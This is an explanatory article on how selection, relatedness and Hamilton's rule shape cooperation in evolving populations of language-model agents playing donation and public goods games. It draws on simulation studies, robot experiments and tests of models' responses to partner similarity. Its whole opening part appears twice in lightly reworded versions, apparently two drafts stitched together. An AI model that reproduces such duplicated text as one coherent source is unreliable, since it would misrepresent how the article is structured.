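# Population structure and multilevel selection in experiments on AI agent cooperation

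## How selection acts on a population of AI agents in a social dilemma

Population structure is the pattern of who meets, copies and replaces whom in a population. Evolutionary biologists study it because it can determine whether individuals that help others spread or die out. Multilevel selection is selection that acts on individuals within groups and on the groups themselves at the same time. Researchers have recently applied both ideas to populations of AI agents, most of them built on large language models (LLMs). Much of such an agent's behaviour comes from its system prompt, a text it receives before it starts work. Anyone can copy that text, change it and give it to a new agent. If people then keep the agents that do well and drop the rest, the population evolves, even if nobody intended it to.

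The concern is mostly with social dilemmas, in which each party does better by taking but all do worse if all take. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many AI assistants, each with a different owner, that send requests to one shared online service. An assistant that sends requests aggressively serves its own user better, but if most assistants do this, the service slows down for everybody. Something similar has already happened to some small code-hosting sites, which went down because programs gathering training data for language models sent them too much traffic.

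### Three conditions for evolution

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for a population to evolve by natural selection: its members must differ from one another, those differences must affect how many offspring each member leaves, and offspring must resemble their parents. A population can meet these conditions without genes.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, argue that deployed LLM agents meet all three conditions for selection. The agents vary because they run on different base models and prompts. They reproduce unequally because users and developers favour the ones that do their tasks well. Later agents inherit prompts and models from earlier ones. In experiments, agents usually inherit traits through a heritable prompt, which is a system prompt or written strategy that differs between agents and is copied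 with them. A lineage is an agent variant and all its descendants by copying and mutation.

Text that one agent copies from another counts as inheritance only to the extent that it predicts behaviour. Willis and colleagues asked three language models to write strategies under either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" instruction, producing 512 strategies for each model and instruction in each game, and had the same model turn each strategy into code. An agent that copies another adopts its model and instruction, then draws a new strategy from the matching set. The researchers ran every strategy against all possible histories of a four-player, seven-round game in which players could contribute to a common pool. Claude Haiku 4.5's Collective strategies cooperated 68% of the time and its Selfish ones 8%. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the figures were 39% and 14%. The inherited instruction therefore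 makes much less difference to behaviour in Gemini than in Claude, so selection between Gemini's two instructions has less behavioural variation to act on.

### The donation game and the public goods game

Most of the theory uses two games. In the donation game a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b larger than c, and a defector gives nothing. Nowak and Sigmund (2007), in *How Populations Cohere*, measure both quantities in fitness, that is, in reproductive success. For AI agents that means the number of copies an agent can expect to leave. One might picture an agent that spends part of its budget checking another agent's work. When both partners choose at once, with b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are these:

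| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Defector earns | b = 3 | 0 |

The public goods game extends this to a group of n agents. Each cooperator pays c into a pool, the experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor M, and all n members share the result equally, including those who paid nothing. M lies between 1 and n. Since it is above 1, the group gains from every contribution. Since it is below n, the contributor gets back only M/n of what it paid in. With n = 4, M = 2 and c = 1:

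| Other cooperators in the group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Defector earns | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

In a group of four, each agent earns 1 if all cooperate and nothing if all defect. Yet in every column the defector earns 0.5 more than the cooperator, a difference equal to c(1 − M/n).

### Why defectors spread in a well-mixed population

In a well-mixed population, every agent is equally likely to meet, and to compete with, every other. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) uses this idealisation as the baseline for judging the effect of any structure.

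Let x be the share of cooperators in a large well-mixed population playing the donation game. Any agent, whatever its own type, meets a cooperator with probability x and so receives bx on average. A cooperator also pays c. Cooperators therefore earn bx − c and defectors earn bx, and the defectors' lead is c at every value of x. With b = 3 and c = 1:

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Population average |
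|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10% | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Agents that earn more leave more copies, so the population moves down the table. At each step defectors earn more than cooperators, but everyone earns less than before, and a defector at the bottom earns less than a cooperator did at the top. This can happen because the number of copies an agent leaves depends on how its earnings compare with those of its contemporaries, not with those of earlier populations.

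In a large well-mixed population, increasing the benefit b does not affect the defectors' lead, because both types gain equally. In a small population, a larger b increases the lead. *Cost Optimisation of Individual-Based Institutional Reward Incentives for Promoting Cooperation* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2024) gives the exact lead in a population of N agents as c + b/(N − 1). The second term arises because an agent cannot meet itself, so a cooperator has one fewer cooperator among its possible partners than a defector has. With N = 20 and c = 1, the lead is about 1.16 when b = 3 and about 2.58 when b = 30.

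### One generation, step by step

An experiment of this kind repeats four steps: play, score, copy and mutate. In Willis and colleagues' version, 512 agents play in randomly formed groups until each has taken part in four games of 20 rounds. The program adds up each agent's rewards and rescales the total to between 0 and 1. Each agent is then paired with another agent at random and may copy its model and instruction. Finally, each agent's model and instruction each have a 0.25% chance of changing to a random alternative. The loop runs for 2,000 generations, and the researchers repeated the simulation 100 times for each game and group size.

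The copying step is where designs differ most. One common rule keeps the top scorers and discards the rest. Vallinder and Hughes used it with 12 agents over 10 generations: the six agents with the most resources survive, and six new ones write their strategies after reading those of the survivors. Under this rule only rank counts, so a tiny lead is worth as much as a huge one. Suppose that 12 agents play the donation game above, each meeting every other once, and that nine of them always cooperate and three always defect. The three defectors come top, and three of the nine tied cooperators survive by lot. If every survivor leaves one exact copy, the next generation has six of each type. The six defectors then fill the whole top half, and cooperation is gone after two rounds of selection. (In Vallinder and Hughes's own experiment donors learned how their partners had behaved earlier, so their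 agents had more options than this arithmetic allows.)

The other common rule is gentler. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, borrowed a function from statistical physics, the Fermi function, to set the probability that one agent replaces another. In its imitation form, an agent with payoff π picks another at random, with payoff π′, and copies it with probability

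p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(π′ − π)))

The number β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0 payoffs have no effect, and the agent copies the other with probability 0.5. As β grows, the agent becomes nearly certain to adopt the strategy of whichever of the two earned more. In the large donation game above, defectors earn 1 more than cooperators on average. With β = 1, a cooperator that compares itself with a defector therefore switches with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73, and a defector that compares itself with a cooperator switches with probability 0.27. If half the population cooperates and every agent makes one such comparison, cooperators fall to about 38% in one generation, whereas keeping only the top half by payoff would remove them all.

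The strength of selection under the Fermi rule depends on both β and the scale of the payoffs. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* points out that adding the same amount to every payoff leaves the rule unchanged, while multiplying every payoff by a factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor. Willis and colleagues set β = 1 on payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An agent with the lowest possible payoff would therefore copy one with the highest only 73% of the time when comparing the two, which is fairly mild selection. Their results changed with β, but their qualitative conclusion did not. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) derives that when two types' payoffs always differ by a fixed amount, that difference is the only feature of the game that affects Fermi imitation. In the donation game, raising b therefore cannot help cooperators under this rule either,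 as long as the population is large and well mixed.

Copying is probabilistic, so chance has a large effect in small populations. With 20 agents, b = 3, c = 1 and weak selection (β = 0.1), the formulas of Traulsen and colleagues and Duong and colleagues together imply that the descendants of a single cooperator among defectors have a 1.3% chance of taking over the population. The chance is 12% for a single defector among cooperators, and would be 5% for either if payoffs had no effect. Selection therefore favours the defector, but a single run that ends in cooperation or defection is poor evidence, so experimenters need many runs. At β = 1, the single defector's chance rises to about 69% and the single cooperator's is negligible.

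All of this assumes that higher payoffs lead to more copying. Willis and colleagues note that their model leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs. They offer it as a guide to the direction of selection, not to its speed in a real population of users.

### Defection by reasoning and defection by copying

There are two separate arguments for defection in the donation game, and Nowak and Sigmund give both for the prisoner's dilemma, the wider class of games to which it belongs. In the first, a player who thinks through a single game defects because defecting earns more whether the other player cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (0 instead of −1). The second argument concerns a population and doesn't require anyone to think. Each agent follows its inherited strategy, defectors earn more, and others copy them more often, so after enough generations few cooperators remain.

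Cooperation among LLM agents can fall because individual agents turn to defection or because selection spreads defecting strategies, and a graph of the decline looks much the same in both cases. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) gives an example of the first, reporting that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, become free-riders in public goods games. In the simulations of Willis and colleagues, the language models reason only when they write the strategies, which then stay fixed. If Selfish agents come to fill the population, it is because other agents copied them.

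Many designs mix selection with the agents' own reasoning. Vallinder and Hughes tell every agent that its goal is to finish with as many units as possible and that the best-performing half will survive. New agents then write their own strategies after reading those of the survivors. If donations fall over the generations, the generous agents may have failed to survive, or the new agents may have drawn their own conclusions from the instructions. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) explicitly distinguishes the two processes. Its simple rule-based agents copy the strategies of higher earners with small mutations, while its LLM agents copy no parameters and instead observe outcomes, propose norms in words and vote on which to adopt. I think change among the LLM agents is closer to deliberation than to natural selection.

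## How selection acts on a population of AI agents in a social dilemma

Population structure is the pattern of who meets, copies and replaces whom in a population. Evolutionary biologists study it because it can determine whether individuals that help others spread or die out. Multilevel selection means that selection can act on individuals within groups and on the groups themselves at the same time. Researchers have recently applied both ideas to populations of AI agents, most of them built on large language models (LLMs). Much of an LLM agent's behaviour comes from its system prompt, a text it receives before it starts work. Anyone can copy that text, change it and give it to a new agent. If people keep the agents that do well and drop the rest, the population evolves, whether or not anyone intended it to.

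The concern is mostly with social dilemmas, where each party does better by taking but all do worse if all take. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many AI assistants, each with a different owner, that send requests to one shared online service. An assistant that sends requests aggressively serves its own user better, but if most of them do it, the service slows down for everybody. Similarly, programs gathering training data for language models have already taken down some small code-hosting sites by sending them too much traffic.

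### Three conditions for evolution

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for a population to evolve by natural selection: its members must differ from one another, these differences must affect how many offspring each member leaves, and offspring must resemble their parents. A population can meet these conditions with or without genes.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, argue that deployed LLM agents meet all three conditions for selection. The agents vary because they run on different base models and prompts. They reproduce unequally because users and developers favour the ones that do their tasks well. They inherit traits because prompts and models pass from earlier agents to later ones. In experiments, agents usually inherit traits through a heritable prompt, which is a system prompt or written strategy that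 differs between agents and is copied with them. A lineage is an agent variant and all its descendants by copying and mutation.

A copied text counts as inheritance only to the extent that it predicts behaviour. Willis and colleagues asked three language models to write strategies under either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" instruction, 512 strategies for each model and instruction in each game, and had the same model turn each strategy into code. An agent copies another's model and instruction, then draws a new strategy from the matching set. The researchers ran every strategy against all possible histories of a four-player, seven-round game in which players could pay into a common pool. Claude Haiku 4.5's Collective strategies cooperated 68% of the time and its Selfish ones 8%, compared with 39% and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The inherited instruction therefore affects behaviour much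 less in Gemini than in Claude, so selection between Gemini's two instructions has less variation in behaviour to act on.

### The donation game and the public goods game

Most of the theory uses two games. In the donation game a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b larger than c, and a defector gives nothing. Nowak and Sigmund (2007), in *How Populations Cohere*, measure both quantities in fitness, that is, in reproductive success. For AI agents that means the number of copies an agent can expect to leave. One might picture an agent that spends part of its budget checking another agent's work. When both partners choose at once, with b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are these:

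| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Defector earns | b = 3 | 0 |

The public goods game extends this to a group of n agents. Each cooperator pays c into a pool, the experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor M, and all n members share the result equally, including those who paid nothing. M lies between 1 and n. Since it is above 1, the group gains from every contribution. Since it is below n, the contributor gets back only a fraction M/n of what it paid in. With n = 4, M = 2 and c = 1:

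| Other cooperators in the group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Defector earns | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Each player earns 1 when all four cooperate and nothing when all four defect. Yet in every column, a defector earns 0.5 more than a cooperator, a difference equal to c(1 − M/n).

### Why defectors spread in a well-mixed population

In a well-mixed population, every agent is equally likely to meet and compete with every other. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) uses this idealisation as the baseline for judging the effect of any structure.

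Let x be the share of cooperators in a large well-mixed population playing the donation game. Any agent, whatever its own type, meets a cooperator with probability x and so receives bx on average. A cooperator also pays c. Cooperators therefore earn bx − c and defectors earn bx, and the defectors' lead is c at every value of x. With b = 3 and c = 1:

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Population average |
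|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10% | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In every row of the table, defectors earn more than cooperators. Agents that earn more leave more copies, so defectors become more common and the population moves down the table. Both types earn less with each row, and a defector in the bottom row earns less than a cooperator in the top row. This doesn't slow the decline, because the number of copies an agent leaves depends only on how its earnings compare with those of other agents at the same time.

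In a large well-mixed population, raising the benefit b does not reduce the defectors' lead, because both types gain equally. In a small one, it widens the lead. *Cost Optimisation of Individual-Based Institutional Reward Incentives for Promoting Cooperation* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2024) gives the exact lead in a population of N agents as c + b/(N − 1). The extra term arises because an agent cannot meet itself, so a cooperator has one fewer cooperator among its possible partners than a defector has. With N = 20 and c = 1, the lead is about 1.16 when b = 3 and about 2.58 when b = 30.

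### One generation, step by step

An experiment of this kind repeats four steps: play, score, copy and mutate. In Willis and colleagues' version, 512 agents play in randomly formed groups until each has taken part in four games of 20 rounds. The program adds up each agent's rewards and rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1. Each agent may then copy the model and instruction of one other agent, chosen at random. After that, each agent's model and instruction each have a 0.25% chance of changing to a random alternative. The researchers ran the simulation for 2,000 generations and repeated it 100 times for each game and group size.

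Designs differ most in the copying step. One common rule keeps the top scorers and discards the rest. Vallinder and Hughes used it with 12 agents over 10 generations: the six agents with the most resources survive, and six new ones write their strategies after reading those of the survivors. Under this rule only rank counts, so a tiny lead is worth as much as a huge one. Suppose that 12 agents play the donation game above, each meeting every other once, and that nine of them always cooperate and three always defect. The three defectors come top, and three of the nine tied cooperators survive by lot. If every survivor leaves one exact copy, the next generation has six of each type. The six defectors then fill the whole top half, and cooperation is gone after two rounds of selection. (In Vallinder and Hughes's own experiment donors learned how their partners had behaved earlier, so their agents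 had more options than this arithmetic allows.)

The Fermi imitation rule is gentler. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, borrowed a function from statistical physics, the Fermi function, to set the probability that one agent replaces another. In its imitation form, an agent with payoff π picks another at random, with payoff π′, and copies it with probability

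p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(π′ − π)))

The number β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0, payoffs have no effect and an agent switches to the other strategy with probability 0.5. As β grows, the agent becomes nearly certain to end up with the more successful of the two strategies. In the large donation game above, defectors earn 1 more than cooperators on average. With β = 1, a cooperator that compares itself with a defector switches with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73, and a defector that compares itself with a cooperator switches with probability 0.27. If half the population cooperates and every agent compares itself with one randomly chosen agent, cooperators fall to about 38% in one generation, whereas keeping only the top half of agents by payoff would remove them all.

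A value of β means little without the scale of the payoffs. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) points out that adding the same amount to every payoff leaves the Fermi rule unchanged, while multiplying every payoff by some factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor. Willis and colleagues set β = 1 on payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so their best possible agent would convert their worst possible one only 73% of the time, which is fairly mild selection. Their results changed with β, but their qualitative conclusion did not. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) shows that when two types' payoffs always differ by a fixed amount, that amount is the only feature of the game that affects Fermi imitation. Raising b in the donation game therefore cannot help cooperators under this rule either, as long as the population is large and well mixed.

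Because copying is random, chance has a large effect on small populations. With 20 agents, b = 3, c = 1 and weak selection (β = 0.1), the formulas of Traulsen and colleagues and Duong and colleagues give a single cooperator among defectors a 1.3% chance that its descendants take over the whole population, compared with 12% for a single defector among cooperators. If payoffs made no difference, either chance would be 5%. Selection therefore clearly favours the defector here, but a single run is poor evidence of which strategy selection favours, so an experimenter needs many runs. At β = 1, the lone defector's chance rises to about 69% and the lone cooperator's is negligible.

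All of this assumes that agents with higher payoffs are copied more often. Willis and colleagues note that their model leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs. They offer it as a guide to the direction of selection and do not predict how fast a real population of users would move in that direction.

### Defection by reasoning and defection by copying

The payoffs of the donation game support two arguments for defection, and Nowak and Sigmund give both for the prisoner's dilemma, the wider class of games that includes it. In the first, which needs only one game, a player reasons that defecting yields more against both a cooperator (3 instead of 2) and a defector (0 instead of −1), and so defects. The second concerns a population and doesn't require agents to reason. Each agent follows its inherited strategy, defectors earn more, others copy them more often, and after enough generations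 few cooperators remain.

Cooperation among LLM agents can fall because the agents themselves decide to defect or because selfish strategies are copied, and a graph of the decline looks much the same in both cases. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, become free-riders in public goods games through their own decisions. In the simulations of Willis and colleagues, the language models write the strategies beforehand and never revise them, so if Selfish agents come to fill the population, it is because other agents copied them.

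Some designs combine selection with the agents' own reasoning. Vallinder and Hughes tell every agent that its goal is to finish with as many units as possible and that the best-performing half will survive. New agents then write their own strategies after reading the survivors'. If donations fall over the generations, generous agents may have failed to survive, or new agents may have concluded from the instructions that they should give less. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) explicitly distinguishes the two processes. Its simple rule-based agents copy the strategies of higher earners, with small mutations, whereas its LLM agents copy no parameters and instead observe outcomes, propose norms in words and vote on which to adopt. Change among those LLM agents is probably closer to deliberation than to natural selection.

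Experimenters can separate the effect of selection from that of the agents' own strategic reasoning. They can hide the payoffs so that the agents have nothing to strategise about, as Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) did in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They can also add a neutral control, a run with copying and mutation but no selection. If defection rises just as fast in the control, selection is not driving it. The two causes need different remedies. Changing who copies whom can stop a defecting lineage from spreading, but it will do little about a model that works out afresh in every game that defection brings a higher payoff.

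### What an experimenter can change

The proof that defectors spread assumes a well-mixed population, where cooperators and defectors meet cooperators at the same rate and every agent competes with every other. A population need not have either feature. Nowak and colleagues note that the network of who interacts with whom can differ from the network of who replaces whom, and that changing the population's structure can reverse the outcome of selection.

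An experimenter can therefore change who meets whom. Once cooperators meet cooperators more often than defectors do, the benefit b no longer cancels out when their scores are compared. The experimenter can separately set the range of competition, meaning the set of agents whose scores are compared when copies are made. This may be an agent's own group, its neighbours or the whole population. If groups reproduce as units, a group full of cooperators can leave more copies than a group full of defectors, even though defectors outscore cooperators within every mixed group. Agents may stay where their lineage began or move, and movement brings defectors into groups that had none. Partners may meet once or many times, and a defector can lose an exploited partner's future cooperation only if they meet again.

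## Relatedness: what happens when agents mostly meet copies of themselves

The most direct way to make cooperators meet cooperators is to pair agents with copies of themselves. Suppose that, with probability a, a matchmaking program pairs an agent with another agent running the same heritable prompt, and otherwise pairs it with a random member of a large population. The agents play the donation game as before, and each still competes with the whole population to leave copies.

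If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability a + (1 − a)x, because all its copies cooperate and a random partner does so with probability x. A defector meets cooperators only in the random matches, so with probability (1 − a)x. On average, then,

a cooperator earns b[a + (1 − a)x] − c,

a defector earns b(1 − a)x,

and the cooperator's lead is ab − c. The share x cancels out, so cooperators gain ground whenever ab exceeds c, whether they are rare or common. With b = 3 and c = 1 they need a above 1/3. When half the population cooperates, the payoffs are these:

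| Chance a of meeting a copy | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Cooperator's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | −1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.20 | −0.40 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | +0.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | +2.00 |

Under Fermi imitation with β = 1, one generation at a = 0.5 increases cooperators from 50% of the population to about 56%, whereas random matching cut them to 38%.

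This condition is a case of Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. The rule states that a costly helpful behaviour spreads when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between the helper and the recipient. Under the matching rule above, r equals a. Raising b did nothing for cooperators in a large well-mixed population, but it helps them here. At b = 10, they need only a little more than a 10% chance of meeting a copy.

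The rule also applies to the public goods game. With n = 4, M = 2 and c = 1, a contributor's net cost is 0.5, and it gives 0.5 to each of the three others, or 1.5 in total. Contributing therefore spreads when r exceeds 0.5/1.5, which is again 1/3. In general, the threshold is (n − M)/(M(n − 1)).

For the derivation to apply in practice, the program must start at least two instances of each variant, because a single new mutant would have no copies to meet. Agents must also compete with the whole population, since competition among relatives can cancel the advantage of helping them.

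### Estimating relatedness from match logs

Few populations come with a known a, but an experimenter can estimate r from a record of who met whom. Give each agent a score p for its heritable tendency to cooperate, and let q be its partner's score. van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, writes relatedness as

r = Cov(p, q) / Var(p),

which is the slope of a regression of partners' scores on agents' own scores. If every agent either always cooperates or always defects, the slope is just the share of cooperators among cooperators' partners minus the share among defectors' partners. *Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele* (2012) shows why that difference matters: the paper derives a cooperator's lead as −c plus b times exactly this quantity.

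Suppose that a log holds 500 matches. Each goes into the table twice, once from each side:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators' records | 260 | 140 | 400 |
| Defectors' records | 140 | 460 | 600 |

Cooperators met cooperators in 65% of their matches, and defectors met cooperators in 23% of theirs, so r, the difference between the two rates, is about 0.42. With b = 3 and c = 1, rb is about 1.26, which is greater than c, so selection favours cooperation. The 65% alone does not show relatedness. In a well-mixed population where 90% cooperate, cooperators and defectors both meet cooperators 90% of the time, so r is zero.

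Relatedness can also be negative. Because no agent can meet itself, random matching among N agents gives r = −1/(N − 1), or about −0.05 when N = 20. Substituting this value into Hamilton's rule gives defectors a lead of c + b/(N − 1), the same lead Duong and colleagues calculated for small populations.

If agents answer cooperation with cooperation, their moves within a match will resemble each other even when the matching is random, and using those moves to calculate p will overstate r. It is safer to base p on a separate test of each prompt, much as Willis and colleagues ran their strategies against every possible history. In a group game, q should be the average score of the other members. To estimate the margin of error on r, the experimenter should resample whole matches, since the two records of one match are not independent.

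### Which AI agents are kin

In animals, relatedness (r) usually comes from family ties. Hamilton's values run from 1 for clones through one-half for siblings to one-eighth for cousins. When selection acts on the prompts of language model agents, r has to be measured on the prompts, because only what varies can be selected. If every agent in a population runs on the same weights, the weights cannot explain why some agents leave more copies than others, and they do not make an agent's partner any likelier than average to carry its prompt. Two agents with identical weights but different heritable prompts are therefore unrelated as far as selection on prompts is concerned, and should not be treated as clones.

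Which agents count as kin depends on what people copy. In Willis and colleagues' simulations, agents copy both a model and an instruction, so each has its own relatedness. If agents were paired by model alone, and each instruction were equally common on every model, relatedness would be 1 for the model and 0 for the instruction. A cooperative instruction would gain nothing from this pairing. But when a company chooses between two versions of a model by how well their instances do, it selects on weights. For that selection, instances of the same version are kin whatever their prompts.

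Engineers sometimes use "relatedness" differently. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines it by agents' tasks and goals and uses Hamilton's inequality to decide when one machine should help another. This may be a sensible way to divide work, but the designer chooses the relatedness value, so the inequality does not predict which agents would spread if people copied the successful ones.

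*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) comes closer to the biological meaning of relatedness. In its simulation, language-model agents with a "kin morality" leave their remaining resources to their descendants when they die. No agent lives past age 20, so only lineages can last a full 80-step run, and by the end kin-favouring lineages typically have several generations alive at once. The paper calls this a computational instance of Hamilton's rule. But a dying agent has no further use for its resources, so c is near zero and almost any positive relatedness satisfies the rule.

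### Testing the threshold with evolving robots

A real test has to vary r, b and c separately and check whether altruism appears where the rule predicts. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) did this with simulated robots. Eight robots, each a few centimetres long, searched a small arena for eight food items and pushed them to a white wall. Each robot's genome was the 33 connection weights of a neural network, which steered the robot and determined whether it kept or shared the reward for an item. A robot earned c points if it kept the reward. If it shared, it earned nothing and the other seven split b points equally.

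The researchers set relatedness by cloning. A group of eight clones has r = 1, and eight robots drawn at random have r = 0. They mixed clones in fixed proportions to get values in between. For example, in a group with six copies of one genome and one each of two others, the chance that two randomly chosen robots are clones is (6/8) × (5/7), so r is about 0.54. Other mixtures gave values close to 0.25 and 0.75.

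Each population had 200 groups, or 1,600 robots, and evolved for 500 generations. Each robot competed with the whole population to pass on its genome, and its chance of doing so was proportional to its points. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of c to b and ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 500 populations.

The robots began with random genomes and initially shared about half of the food they collected. In every case, sharing became common when r was greater than c/b and rare when r was smaller. At the lowest c/b, 0.01, robots shared heavily at every positive level of relatedness and almost never when unrelated. The cases where r equalled c/b are a more demanding test of the rule, because selection should neither favour nor oppose sharing there, leaving its level to change by chance. Average sharing in these populations did not differ significantly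 from the initial half, but individual populations diverged widely. The standardised variance between them was 0.204, compared with 0.018 where r was greater than c/b and 0.015 where it was smaller.

Hamilton's original derivation assumed that genes have small effects that add up, and the robots' genomes strongly violated this assumption. In two of the treatments, Waibel and colleagues found that over 40% of single mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, and that the effect of a mutation depended on another gene in nearly 60% of cases. Hamilton's rule still predicted the outcome, but the researchers had designed the rewards to be additive, so a shared item was worth the same whoever received it and however many others shared. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the rule holds when genes have large, interacting effects, but it provides little evidence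 about tasks in which cooperation benefits other cooperators more than defectors.

Each robot's score included the help it received. The program never needed to calculate r, because altruists in related groups received more help. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, warn against counting the same offspring twice, once for the individual that received help and again for the one that gave it. If a = 0.5, b = 1.5 and c = 1 in the donation game, a cooperator's lead is −0.25, so cooperation should decline. An experimenter who also credits each cooperator with r times the benefit it provides adds 0.75 and wrongly predicts that cooperation will spread. Adding that credit to the agents' actual scores would make cooperation spread, but only because of the extra points.

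*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* compares only the two extremes, clones and random partners, in populations of 100 simulated robots without memory. Over 500 generations, robots paired with clones evolved to help at high rates in all ten runs. Robots paired with random partners helped less often than they would have through chance collisions, so they had evolved to avoid helping.

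### Placement, tags and greenbeards

In both robot experiments, the researchers arranged the meetings between clones. Assortment can also arise without anyone matching agents by genome or prompt, most simply when offspring stay near their parents. If a program puts each new copy into its parent's pool of agents, the pool fills up with one lineage, and agents meet relatives without recognising them. Moving agents between pools lowers r again. An experimenter can also sort agents by how cooperatively they have recently behaved, which requires no common ancestry.

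Agents may instead choose whom to help by a visible tag, such as a name or a phrase in a message. Biologists call a trait a greenbeard if it gives its carriers a recognisable signal and makes them help others that show it. The name comes from an imaginary gene that produces both a green beard and kindness towards others who have one. Carriers need not be family, but according to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the general, regression-based form of Hamilton's rule still covers greenbeards, because it requires only that r be positive, whatever the reason.

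A greenbeard works as long as the agents that show the signal also help others that show it. Suppose a large population with random matching, b = 3 and c = 1, contains three types of agent. Signalling cooperators show the signal and help any partner that shows it, fakers show it but never help, and plain defectors do neither.

| Population | Signalling cooperator earns | Faker earns | Plain defector earns |
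|---|---|---|---|
| 50% signalling cooperators, no fakers | 1.00 | n/a | 0 |
| 50% signalling cooperators, 1% fakers | 0.99 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 10% signalling cooperators, 40% fakers | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |

Before fakers arrive, signalling cooperators easily beat plain defectors. Fakers receive the same benefits without helping anyone, so they spread even faster. Once fewer than a third of the agents showing the signal cooperate (the fraction is c/b again), signalling cooperators do worse than even plain defectors. Eventually every agent shows the signal, so it no longer predicts who will cooperate.

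Among language-model agents, faking may take only one edit, which keeps the line that produces the password and removes the line about helping those who give it. Pairing agents by their exact heritable prompt, as in the matching rule at the start, is much harder to exploit, because the edited prompt no longer matches the old one and the program pairs the defector with its own copies. Matching by overall text similarity provides much less protection, because a prompt that differs by one line still looks like a relative's.

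### Telling a language model how similar its partner is

Language models can also respond to similarity by reasoning about it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models that their partner's decision-making was between 0% and 100% similar to their own, in steps of ten, and had them play a single prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs came from a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with one point added to every payoff.

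When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it gave a similarity score, six of the nine models went from full defection at 0% to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and also cooperated fully at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, its highest rate, but never at 100%. In one answer at 100%, it reasoned that two identical players would both recognise defection as the dominant choice. Each model was sampled only ten times per score, so small differences between neighbouring scores mean little.

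Many of the models worked out a threshold. They reasoned that if a partner copies their choice with probability s and otherwise defects, cooperating earns 2s and defecting earns 1, so cooperating earns more when s is above one-half. The general condition is sb > c, which is Hamilton's rule with the similarity score in place of r. Kundu and colleagues formalize this idea in a model where an agent that considers changing its strategy expects similar agents to change theirs too. For the public goods game, the model gives the same threshold as relatedness does, (n − M)/(M(n − 1)). When they raised the benefit so that the predicted threshold fell to 20% or 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma reached nearly full cooperation at similarity scores between 10% and 30%.

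The resemblance is only algebraic. An automated analysis of the models' written reasoning found that they mostly justified cooperation by their own payoff and rarely by the welfare of both players, so they weren't favouring relatives. Nothing in the experiment reproduced, so selection could not favour a lineage. By contrast, Waibel and colleagues' robots evolved altruism even though they couldn't tell a clone from a stranger. The score s is information that an agent uses to predict one partner's decision, whereas r describes how heritable differences are distributed across a population's meetings. If all agents share one model and are truthfully told that their decisions are 100% similar, they may all cooperate, but r can still be undefined because there are no heritable differences between them.

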